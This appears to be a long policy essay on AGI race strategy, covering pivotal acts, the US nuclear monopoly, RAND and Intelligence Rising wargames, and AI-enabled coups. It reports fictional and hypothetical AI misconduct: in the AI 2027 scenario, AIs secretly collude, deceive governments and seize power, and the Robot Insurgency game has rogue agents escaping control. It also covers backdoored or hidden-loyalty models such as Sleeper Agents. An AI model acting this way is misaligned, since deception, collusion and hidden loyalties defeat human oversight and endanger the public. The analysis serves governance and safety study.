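Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks that most uses of a lead would not remove the main danger. Even if America's AGI were perfectly safe, everyone could still die if a careless laboratory built an unsafe one months later. He uses the term "pivotal act" for a single action that removes the danger posed by later AI projects.

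In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argues for such an act because he expects the technology to spread. AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, so he expects that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A leader that builds only a weak, safe system would not stop them. He therefore argues that while only one or a few projects have AGI, they have to use it for something drastic enough to prevent the others from ever building an unsafe one. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", using tiny machines to find and destroy the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, and says the example mildly overestimates the power the AGI would need.

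He also argues that no weak and obviously safe AI could carry out a pivotal act. If such an AI could stop every other project, people could probably do it today without AI. An AI that can do what people can't is dangerous unless someone has aligned it, and the alignment has to work on the first serious attempt, because nobody can practice burning the world's chips over and over. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that carried out the act with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks we are not on course to build even that.

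Barnett and Scher are a little more hopeful on this point. They suggest that a project seeking a decisive advantage might be safer if it aimed at one specific capability and made its AI only as intelligent as that capability required. Others have proposed using AGI to copy the minds of the best human researchers into computers and run them at high speed, so that the copies could monitor the world's AI projects and intervene only where necessary. That would destroy less property than burning chips, but it depends on a technology that may need years of experiments on real brains.

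In theory, the leader could carry out a pivotal act without ruling anyone, but a country that could find and destroy every AI chip in China could probably destroy much else. Beijing would see little difference between a pivotal act and a bid for dominance, and would have the same reasons to strike first in either case.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, made the main case against planning for a pivotal act in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he rejects the idea that the first company to build AGI must therefore shut down the rest by force. He argues that well before AGI, the company will have systems that can do things outsiders thought impossible. It can show these to influential people who had dismissed the danger, and they can help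 to regulate the technology.

Critch also thinks the plan does harm years before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that intends to attack its competitors has to hire people who are comfortable with that. Other institutions stop trusting it, and its own staff suspect one another of disloyalty. Some of them leave and tell competitors what they heard. The competitors then fear for their property and perhaps their safety, so they hurry to finish first and take more risks. If the laboratory does succeed, it will feel pressure to act before anyone can stop it, which is a bad state of mind for using a new and poorly understood machine. Critch doesn't object to humanity having weapons that disable computers in an emergency, but doesn't want AI companies planning to build them.

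In a sequel, *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes* (2022), Critch proposed reaching the same safety through many institutions acting in stages. His example is an "immune system" for AI, in which states and companies make the internet far more secure and install devices that can disable a rogue AI's hardware with an electromagnetic pulse. Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening any such plan is, and that a vaguer plan only sounds less frightening. Another participant pointed out that software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated and frequently updated, so a good enough hacker could fool it.

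Others doubted that persuasion would work. One reader told Critch that most people who favour pivotal acts have given up on convincing governments, and that telling them the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help. Rob Bensinger, in the discussion of *What Does It Mean for an AGI to Be ‘Safe’?* (2022), compared the leading project to a fire brigade, which puts out the fire first and asks for everyone's opinion afterwards. The comparison partly supports Critch. People let firefighters break down doors because a public authority gave them that job in advance and can take it away. A company with a private plan to destroy its competitors' hardware has no such permission.

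Another reader questioned a premise that Critch and Yudkowsky share, arguing that if the first AGI is safe, later AIs could exist without destroying the world. The safe AGI might protect people with vaccines, deter attackers by threatening to shut down any AI that harms people, and use its commercial lead to grow faster than everyone else. The reader conceded a serious weakness: safety takes time and money, so less careful projects might overtake the safe one.

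Yudkowsky now emphasises government action. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he calls for an international ban on more capable AI, with the specialised chips gathered in a limited number of supervised data centres. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the states enforcing the ban would destroy it with conventional weapons. He still believes a ban must work everywhere to work at all. But states would enforce it under rules everyone knew beforehand, and enforcement wouldn't depend on anyone building AGI first.

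### The American nuclear monopoly

America has once before been the only country with a weapon that seemed likely to transform war. Its nuclear monopoly lasted four years and six weeks, from the Trinity test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, to the Soviet Union's first bomb test in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949.

Many officials had expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need 20 years. But Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw America's wartime science, had told the secretary of war in 1944 that another capable country could catch up in three or four years. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Groves had underestimated Soviet industry and the Soviet supply of uranium. He also didn't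 know that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Moscow the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied.

America's nuclear arsenal was much smaller than most people imagined, and for most of the monopoly it did not give America a decisive advantage. America had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. The early ones were stored in pieces, and a team of about 40 needed two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. A military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded in May 1949 that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

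Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the country were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviets accepted international control, and John von Neumann favoured attacking at once. President Truman never adopted any of these proposals. In a 1950 broadcast, after the monopoly had ended, he said that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. Shortly afterwards, in September, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

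America also tried to trade its lead for a settlement. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch added penalties for violators that no country could veto. America would give up its bombs in stages, but only once the system of control was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and discuss controls afterwards.

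Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to open their country to inspectors and stop their own work while America still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required America to destroy its bombs with no way to check what the Soviets were building. America also tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. On December 30 the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet agreement. A more generous offer might have failed too, since Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme two weeks after Hiroshima.

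The United States won surprisingly few concessions from Moscow while it alone had the atomic bomb. When the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, Vyacheslav Molotov joked about whether the American secretary of state had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and conceded nothing of importance. The Soviets tightened their hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in 1948, and blockaded West Berlin that summer. Truman sent bombers of the type used against Hiroshima to Britain, though these couldn't carry atomic bombs. West Berlin held out because an airlift supplied it with food and coal until the Soviets lifted the blockade the following May.

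The bomb may still have discouraged Stalin from going further in Berlin, and it probably made America more willing to promise to defend Western Europe, which it did by treaty in April 1949. The historian David Holloway judges in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the monopoly made the Soviets more cautious about using force but also more stubborn in negotiations, because they feared looking weak. If China reacted in the same way, an American lead in AGI might prevent a war over Taiwan while making an agreement on AI harder to reach.

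### How far the comparison holds

In several respects, the story is a fair warning to anyone planning for an AGI lead. Officials overestimated how long they would stay ahead. The leader's success showed the rival that the weapon was possible, and spies supplied much of the other information the rival needed. The leader was unwilling to use force, and its offer of a bargain failed because the two sides disagreed about who should go first and who could inspect whom. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* also concludes that America, which ended the war in a good position, would have been in an even better one if it hadn't created this problem for itself.

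The comparison is imperfect because an AGI, unlike a bomb, may be able to design a better version of itself. If that produced an intelligence explosion, an eight-month lead might be worth far more than Truman's four years. An AGI would also give a president milder options than Truman had. Truman could have stopped the Soviet programme only by starting a war that would have killed millions. A cyberattack might delay a Chinese AGI programme without killing anybody, so a president might be more willing to try it.

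Other differences make a lead in AGI harder to use. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1945, but China has several hundred. America wouldn't attack a rival that couldn't retaliate in kind, so it seems even less likely to attack one that can. Baruch could also offer to lock up a material that had few other uses at the time, but hospitals, banks and factories would be running on AGI, so inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same chips. An AGI might also have aims that conflict with those of the government using it, a problem Truman never had with nuclear weapons.

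### The two endings of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues work through that last possibility in detail. In their scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that does research better than any human. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against its makers. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo in October, and a new committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario has two endings, one for each way the committee could vote.

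In the first, it votes six to four to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and uses its lead to get further ahead. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which is secretly loyal to Agent-4. The lead grows to three months, and China's leader, who fears both America and misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and the president agrees.

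From then on, people make fewer and fewer of the real decisions. Agent-5 advises most senior officials and persuades the armed forces that China is building terrible weapons. China's AI tells its own side the same about America. After a huge arms build-up, the two governments sign a peace deal in 2029 that their AIs have proposed. Under the deal, a jointly designed system called Consensus-1 replaces both AIs. It serves those two misaligned AIs, which didn't want to fight each other, though the public believes it will serve both countries. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

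In the second ending, two members of the committee vote the other way, and OpenBrain slows down. Its researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build a more transparent model, Safer-1. The new model speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and the lead disappears. The president restores it by having the government take over most of the computers of five other American AI companies, which gives OpenBrain five times as much computing power as DeepCent. China again asks for a mutual slowdown and considers going to war to get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but don't agree on any of them.

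By February 2028 a later model, Safer-3, can advise the president. It describes three strategies: hold back and let China overtake, race until America can crush China, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. The president consults advisers and the committee and chooses to race.

The AIs strike the bargain in July. China's AI secretly admits to its American counterpart, by then called Safer-4, that it is misaligned and cares nothing for China, and offers to betray the Chinese government for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs write a public peace treaty that looks generous to both countries and contains the means of enforcing their private deal. Both sides gradually replace their old chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while Beijing hears only about the public treaty. In 2030 a bloodless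 coup that the AIs have planned for years brings down the Chinese government, and the world ends up with a federal government that America plainly controls.

Most people in this ending live very well, but the strategy depends on a lot of luck. The researchers have to solve alignment in a few months. America needs enough spare computing power to regain the lead it gave up. China has to hold back from the war it has been threatening and trust an AI that is willing to betray it. If DeepCent had also aligned its AI, Safer-4 could not have bribed it, and the president's decision to race would have led to a war or an honest compromise.

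The endings also have more in common than the vote suggests. In both, China asks for a slowdown when America could grant one, and America refuses. In both, AIs write the final treaty and deceive at least one of the governments that sign it. How cautious the people in charge choose to be with their own AI decides whether humanity survives, but they never use their lead to get an agreement that the other side understands.

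Kokotajlo and colleagues stated from the start that the second ending was a forecast, not a recommendation. They have since changed their dates. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a date of around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. He has also proposed a plan, AI 2040, in which governments agree to the kind of slowdown that the president in *AI 2027* twice rejects.

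## What officials and experts do in "day after AGI" exercises

Role-playing exercises are some of the only evidence of how people might behave as AGI arrives. RAND has run two-hour sessions in which officials and analysts take roles similar to those of the fictional committee that decides everyone's future in *AI 2027*, and has recorded what they said. Researchers in Britain and America have run longer games, in which teams playing the two rival governments and their AI companies compete with one another.

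### How RAND's games work

RAND calls these exercises "Day After" games. Its researchers used the method to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on information systems, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. In the standard AGI version, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and runs the meeting. Players represent their office's interests but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it, and they need no preparation.

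*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. In the first of two turns, an expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss their options and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the players usually receive worse news. The facilitator then asks what they think of their earlier decisions and, in some sessions, what the government could have done to prevent the crisis. A notetaker records the questions central to the discussion, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans they wished someone had written. RAND's analysts compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario.

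By autumn 2025, RAND had run 52 games using nine scenarios. Girven, who works on the games at RAND, puts the total at more than 1,400 player hours, with about 13 people per game. RAND has since run hundreds of games, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

Nobody plays China in these games. RAND also writes the second turn in advance, so it doesn't depend on what the players chose in the first. If they recommend hacking Chinese data centres, no opposing player retaliates. The notes therefore record what a group of mostly American players would want to do and contain very little about how China would respond.

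### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the race. In the first turn, American intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

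Players first had to decide whether to believe these claims. Many wanted to help American companies with investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving them access to sensitive or even classified data. How fast players wanted to act depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions require only human-level ability, while others stress the ability to reach superhuman levels quickly. A player thinking of human-level ability might see a company with an excellent product and a few years to adapt to it, but one thinking of a quick rise to superhuman levels might think the government has only weeks.

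Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so quickly that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI itself wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to trade some of America's advantage for an understanding with China.

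This repeats the dispute between Aschenbrenner and Fearon, this time among players with two hours to advise the president. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a durable advantage, and what long-term benefits would come from using it. These are sensible questions, but the time to ask them is before spending years racing for AGI. In Two Moonshots, the president's advisers are still asking them even though an American company may already have won the race.

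### Plans that players could not find

Other scenarios focus more on disasters along the way than on the race itself. In Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times in 2025, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

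Players' preferred response in the first turn depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. The government can't easily do all of these, since a president who had sent the fleet towards Taiwan would have trouble asking Beijing for help if the culprit turned out to be an AI. Players therefore looked for measures that would be useful whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

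In all four runs, players wanted to switch off the dangerous machines but didn't know which ones were most at risk, or whether the government could shut them down. They also wanted to set up a back channel to China before any such crisis. In one run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they needed to coordinate a response. In two runs, they discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether to encourage people to destroy robots themselves. Some saw this as civil defence, while others thought people would wreck machines the country needed for its recovery.

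*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten games with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while several countries and groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They were divided on whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people most likely to misuse them.

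RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (November 2026) reports findings from 26 games about economic and social disruption, with players from government, business and civil society. It concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could very quickly put whole categories of workers out of their jobs.

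Governments were also short of information in RAND's European exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments relied on whatever the developer chose to tell them, and that international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis. It suggests using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information out of developers.

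### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, players do face opponents. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total. Two of the four teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet, Google's parent, and China's Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. In a turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, ranging from offering visas to researchers to blockading Taiwan, and divides its research effort among AI projects, and it can keep some of these choices secret. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and the facilitator then decides the results, often by rolling dice.

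The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which is roughly equivalent to AGI and would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Several teams often reach it together on the last turn. Each then rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe, and a single failure means a bad ending for everyone. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe (an invented figure), three systems would all be safe only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). A close finish is therefore dangerous even if every team is fairly careful.

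When the companies' research was public, they nearly always raced each other. In most games, the two governments also raced indirectly by backing their own companies, and in a large minority they competed directly. Companies spent a good deal of time telling governments that safety mattered, then neglected it in their own research. Teams very often stole one another's AI. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In around a third of the most recent games, China took Taiwan's chip factories by force, which slowed AI development but didn't stop it.

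No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This is striking because many of the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n, which is about 7 percent for 43 games. But these games weren't fully independent, because the same three people ran them and compared notes. The limit would also apply only to people playing this game. A team that waits on the last turn gives up its chance to win and has no later turn in which to benefit from its caution, whereas a real company would still be in business the following month.

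Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. Cooperation usually required governments to take charge of their companies, which was easier for the team playing China. A good ending was most likely when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years of game time, and signed agreements with strict verification. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to think it critical that each side promise to let the other keep its own system of government. Such a promise would weaken the motive Katzke and Futerman describe for a preventive attack.

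Even so, at least one team usually broke the agreement. Facilitators asked each team in secret whether it was complying or cheating, and made cheating harder if the players had put more effort into verification. The question may have tempted some teams that wouldn't otherwise have thought of cheating. The facilitators say that running the games has made them much more worried about a war over AI. They also find a Chinese victory easier to accept than they once did, especially if an agreement protects the independence of Western countries.

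### How much the games can prove

The weight of an exercise's findings depends partly on who played. Robot Insurgency had 50 players across its four runs, 17 of them current or former government officials. Eleven of those 17 were in a single session. Another session had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. When a group like that reports that it can't find a plan, the government may not have one, or the junior analysts may never have seen it. The same complaint carries more weight from the session where every player had served in government.

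Intelligence Rising has a similar problem in how it portrays China. Players on the Chinese team tended to take safety seriously and to be more consistent than the American team, whose policy could change after each election. But 21 of the 43 games took place in Britain and seven in the United States, and the locations listed for the rest don't include China. The pattern therefore mostly shows how Western players imagine Chinese leaders, and it would be a risky basis for a negotiating strategy.

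The rules also influence the findings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that governments were nearly always slow and reactive, but they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. The three facilitators helped create the game, decided the results of players' actions, and later identified the patterns. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the others. They disclose all this, and their observations are still useful, but an independent team with different rules might find different patterns.

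Players in a game don't have to live with the results of their decisions. If a player recommends a blockade, no sailors die. This could make players more reckless than a real president. They could also be more cautious, because colleagues are watching and they get none of the rewards that tempt a real company to deploy.

Sean Lawson is worried about how people use such scenarios. In October 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies were preparing for the aftermath of a disaster. The companies thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, or even power and water, and expected it within six to 12 months. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, replies that people in cybersecurity have followed the same script for thirty years, treating a catastrophe as inevitable and assuming the public will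 panic. He says journalists then take the exercise as evidence of the threat because such serious people are worried.

That objection rules out citing Robot Insurgency as evidence that AI will escape, since RAND wrote the escape into the scenario. It is a much weaker objection to what players learned about their own preparations. One session is enough to reveal that senior officials don't know whom to call in Beijing, or that they disagree about what AGI means, though even a hundred sessions wouldn't show how likely the scenario is. Girven describes the purpose of the games as "not prediction but preparedness", and they are much better suited to preparedness.

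Games can also test whether a proposed remedy would help. Smith and colleagues suggest running Robot Insurgency again with players who can quickly trace the attack to its source. If those players still can't agree on what to do, slow tracing was not the earlier players' main problem.

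## Who holds power inside the winning side

In the games where teams compete, each team represents a whole country, so a win for the American team counts as a win for America. In a real country of 340 million people, someone has to give the AI its orders on everyone else's behalf, and in *AI 2027* a small committee of executives and officials does this. When a politician promises that "we" will win the race, "we" might mean the citizens, the president, the head of a company, or a few people acting together. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* also leaves open whether citizens or rulers would hold political power if their country came to dominate the world.

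Power is unequal today, but no one has enough of it to ignore everyone else. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But over two billion live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1 percent of it.

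### Why rulers have needed other people

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly and avoided using force. Within three hours, 190 members had entered the chamber and voted to lift the order, and Yoon complied before dawn. Although he was commander-in-chief, he needed hundreds of people to carry out his orders.

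A rough calculation shows how much protection this gives. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is about one in 23,000. With only ten people, it is about 90 percent. These numbers are invented, and real soldiers influence one another, so a whole unit may obey or refuse together. But a plotter who can replace 990 of the 1,000 people with machines still has a far better chance of keeping the plot secret.

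Officials and workers provide a slower version of the same check. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests only because economies, states and cultures needed people to take part. A government funded by income tax has to keep its people healthy, educated and willing to work. If most of its revenue came from AI companies' profits, it could withstand a general strike. Nobody has to plan this, because each ministry and company that replaces people with AI may only be trying to save money.

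The law has also relied on human limits more than is usually acknowledged. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that these limits constrained every earlier expansion of presidential power and that AI removes them. A president who wanted to search the tax records of every political opponent would once have needed thousands of officials, some of whom would have leaked the plan to the press. An AI could run the search overnight without disclosing it to anyone.

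### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. It describes three mechanisms: AI workforces loyal to one person, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

A head of government could build a loyal workforce openly, because there would be respectable reasons to replace soldiers and civil servants. Robots would spare soldiers' lives, and AI clerks could work without breaks. The danger depends on whom the replacements obey. Soldiers decide largely for themselves whether to follow an illegal order, but robots running the same model would in effect all make the same decision. This could also work in the public's favour. If the developers had trained the model to refuse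 illegal orders, and nobody could retrain it in secret, all the robots would refuse at once, whereas no general can guarantee that every soldier would.

Hidden loyalties are a way around that protection. A chief executive could have a few engineers train a model that behaves normally and passes its tests, but serves the executive at a critical moment. The armed forces could then buy it. Because each generation of AI helps train the next, later models could inherit the loyalty without anyone inserting it again.

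Experiments suggest that a developer could train hidden behavior into a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behavior. Auditors have had some success when they can look inside a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. A chief executive who wanted to keep such an aim secret would presumably conceal it better than researchers setting a test.

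A few people could gain power without tampering with the strongest system if only they had access to it. They could use it for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design while everyone else had something weaker. Anthropic used Mythos Preview privately for six weeks, which gave its staff no great power over anyone. But if AI made research five times as fast, six weeks of private use would equal about seven months of ordinary progress.

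Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that police, auditors and armies will increasingly need AI to protect people from other AI. If one company's system is vastly better than the rest, all these institutions will depend on that company, and we may have to rely "entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". Cotra thinks such a company might even keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threaten the American military. Fearon's point about factories applies here too, since a company would find it hard to build an arsenal without its government noticing, but it wouldn't need one if the army already ran on its software.

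### The safeguards and their costs

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to write and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, to audit their systems for secret loyalties, and to share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for official use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If the army used models from three companies, a plotter would have to corrupt all three or rely on one being enough.

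Cotra suggests two rules that go further. Companies would have to let anyone buy any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would check that they did both.

The sales rule directly addresses exclusive access, but it conflicts with other kinds of safety. Thieves could use a model that finds flaws in a bank's software, and Chinese companies could train on its outputs, which would reduce the country's lead. A narrower rule might give the model only to Congress, the courts and a few independent auditors. Hadshar similarly suggests, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, that several branches of government should have the best AI.

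It is better for an AI to obey the law than to obey a chief executive. But laws are often vague, and a president with a compliant legislature can change them. An AI that did whatever the law allowed might have helped many elected leaders dismantle their democracies by passing new laws. A reader of Cotra's essay worried that the government is more likely to nationalise the AI companies, wholly or in part, and that the president's officials would then choose whom the AI obeys.

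### An estimate of 23 percent

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November 2026 post from Forethought's newsletter, gives a probability of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The cut-off is arbitrary, but China's Politburo, which began its current term in 2022 with 24 members, would fall just under it if it ruled the world.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers achieve intent alignment, so AI obeys the people in charge of it. Someone who gives both a 50 percent chance should put this danger at about 12 percent and count the risk from failed alignment separately. The figure is more disturbing because this risk remains even after alignment succeeds, since obedient AI makes a loyal army possible.

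More than half of the danger comes from routes that include a head of government. The two biggest are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI, and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company head acts without a head of government add up to about 8 percent. They are less likely mainly because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and stop it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives the same reason for thinking that a private company is less likely to end up ruling the world than a government project or an international consortium.

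Still, 8 percent is about a third of the total. The argument for keeping it low also depends on a government that watches closely and wants to intervene. In September 2026, AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. A government that learns about a company's best model from the company may not notice in time to intervene.

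The figures from nonplus combine gut estimates with the output of a simple model, whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and they have wide ranges. Breaking a guess into parts can expose contradictions, but it adds no evidence, and small errors in the parts multiply. Few people can tell by introspection whether they believe something at 40 percent or 60 percent, but the difference matters for a route that needs three things to happen. If each has a 40 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the route has a 6.4 percent chance. If each has a 60 percent chance, the route has a 21.6 percent chance.

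We can't check these guesses against past cases either, because nobody has used superintelligence to take over the world. The 23 percent is best read as one careful person's judgment that the danger is serious but far from certain. The ranking of the routes deserves more trust than the total, because it rests on reasons that others can examine, such as who commands the army.

### The checks that still work

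Courts and voters still have some power over AI companies. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm to minors, the same week that the lobbying group Leading the Future reported no new donations for the previous quarter. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, recall that the group launched with more than $100 million, some of it from OpenAI's Greg Brockman, to discourage politicians from regulating AI. Three weeks before the midterm elections, voters wanted regulation, and groups campaigning for AI safety had become a major source of political money.

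Rival companies also limit each other's power. Cotra considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable today, so a ministry that distrusted one could switch to the other. Keeping several companies about equally capable would preserve that choice, but a tighter race also leaves each less time for safety.

These checks may be too slow for the period when they matter most. Americans elect a Congress every 24 months, so if an eight-month lead began at a random time, it would have only a one in three chance of including a national election. Hadshar doubts that checks which evolved over centuries to work at human speed will work at AI speed. Elections might also continue without deciding much. In a scenario 80,000 Hours describes, voters choose whichever candidate offers the best material rewards and are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and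 investment and shape what people believe.

A company can also restrain a government. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department moved to shut the company out of defence work. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* treats the dispute as a warning. The essay also reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A president who wanted to control American AI would therefore need to win over or force out only a handful of executives.

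### Whether an autocracy's victory would be worse

Those who want America to stay ahead can accept all this and still argue that a Chinese victory would be worse. Their reasoning is that a ruler who already controls the courts, the press and the army doesn't need a coup, whereas a winner in a democracy would have to overthrow its institutions and might fail. The estimates by nonplus partly support this view, since an autocracy overtaking the democracies is one of the two largest routes.

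Some researchers think AI is less useful to autocrats than people fear. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that it has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) finds that it gives dictators scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines citizens using AI agents to compare politicians' claims with the evidence and their past statements. These are good reasons for hope about the AI people use now, but they are much weaker if the ruler has superintelligence and citizens have only the AI the ruler allows them.

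Measures meant to beat an autocracy can weaken checks on power at home. Suppose a small group would end up in control after 80 percent of Chinese victories but only 20 percent of American ones, and each country is equally likely to win. The overall chance of small-group control is then 50 percent. If America raised its chance of winning to 70 percent and changed nothing else, the overall chance would fall to 38 percent. But if it did so through a secret national project under the president's personal control, and this doubled the risk after an American victory to 40 percent, the overall chance would rise to 52 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who fears Beijing most should still care how Washington organises its project.

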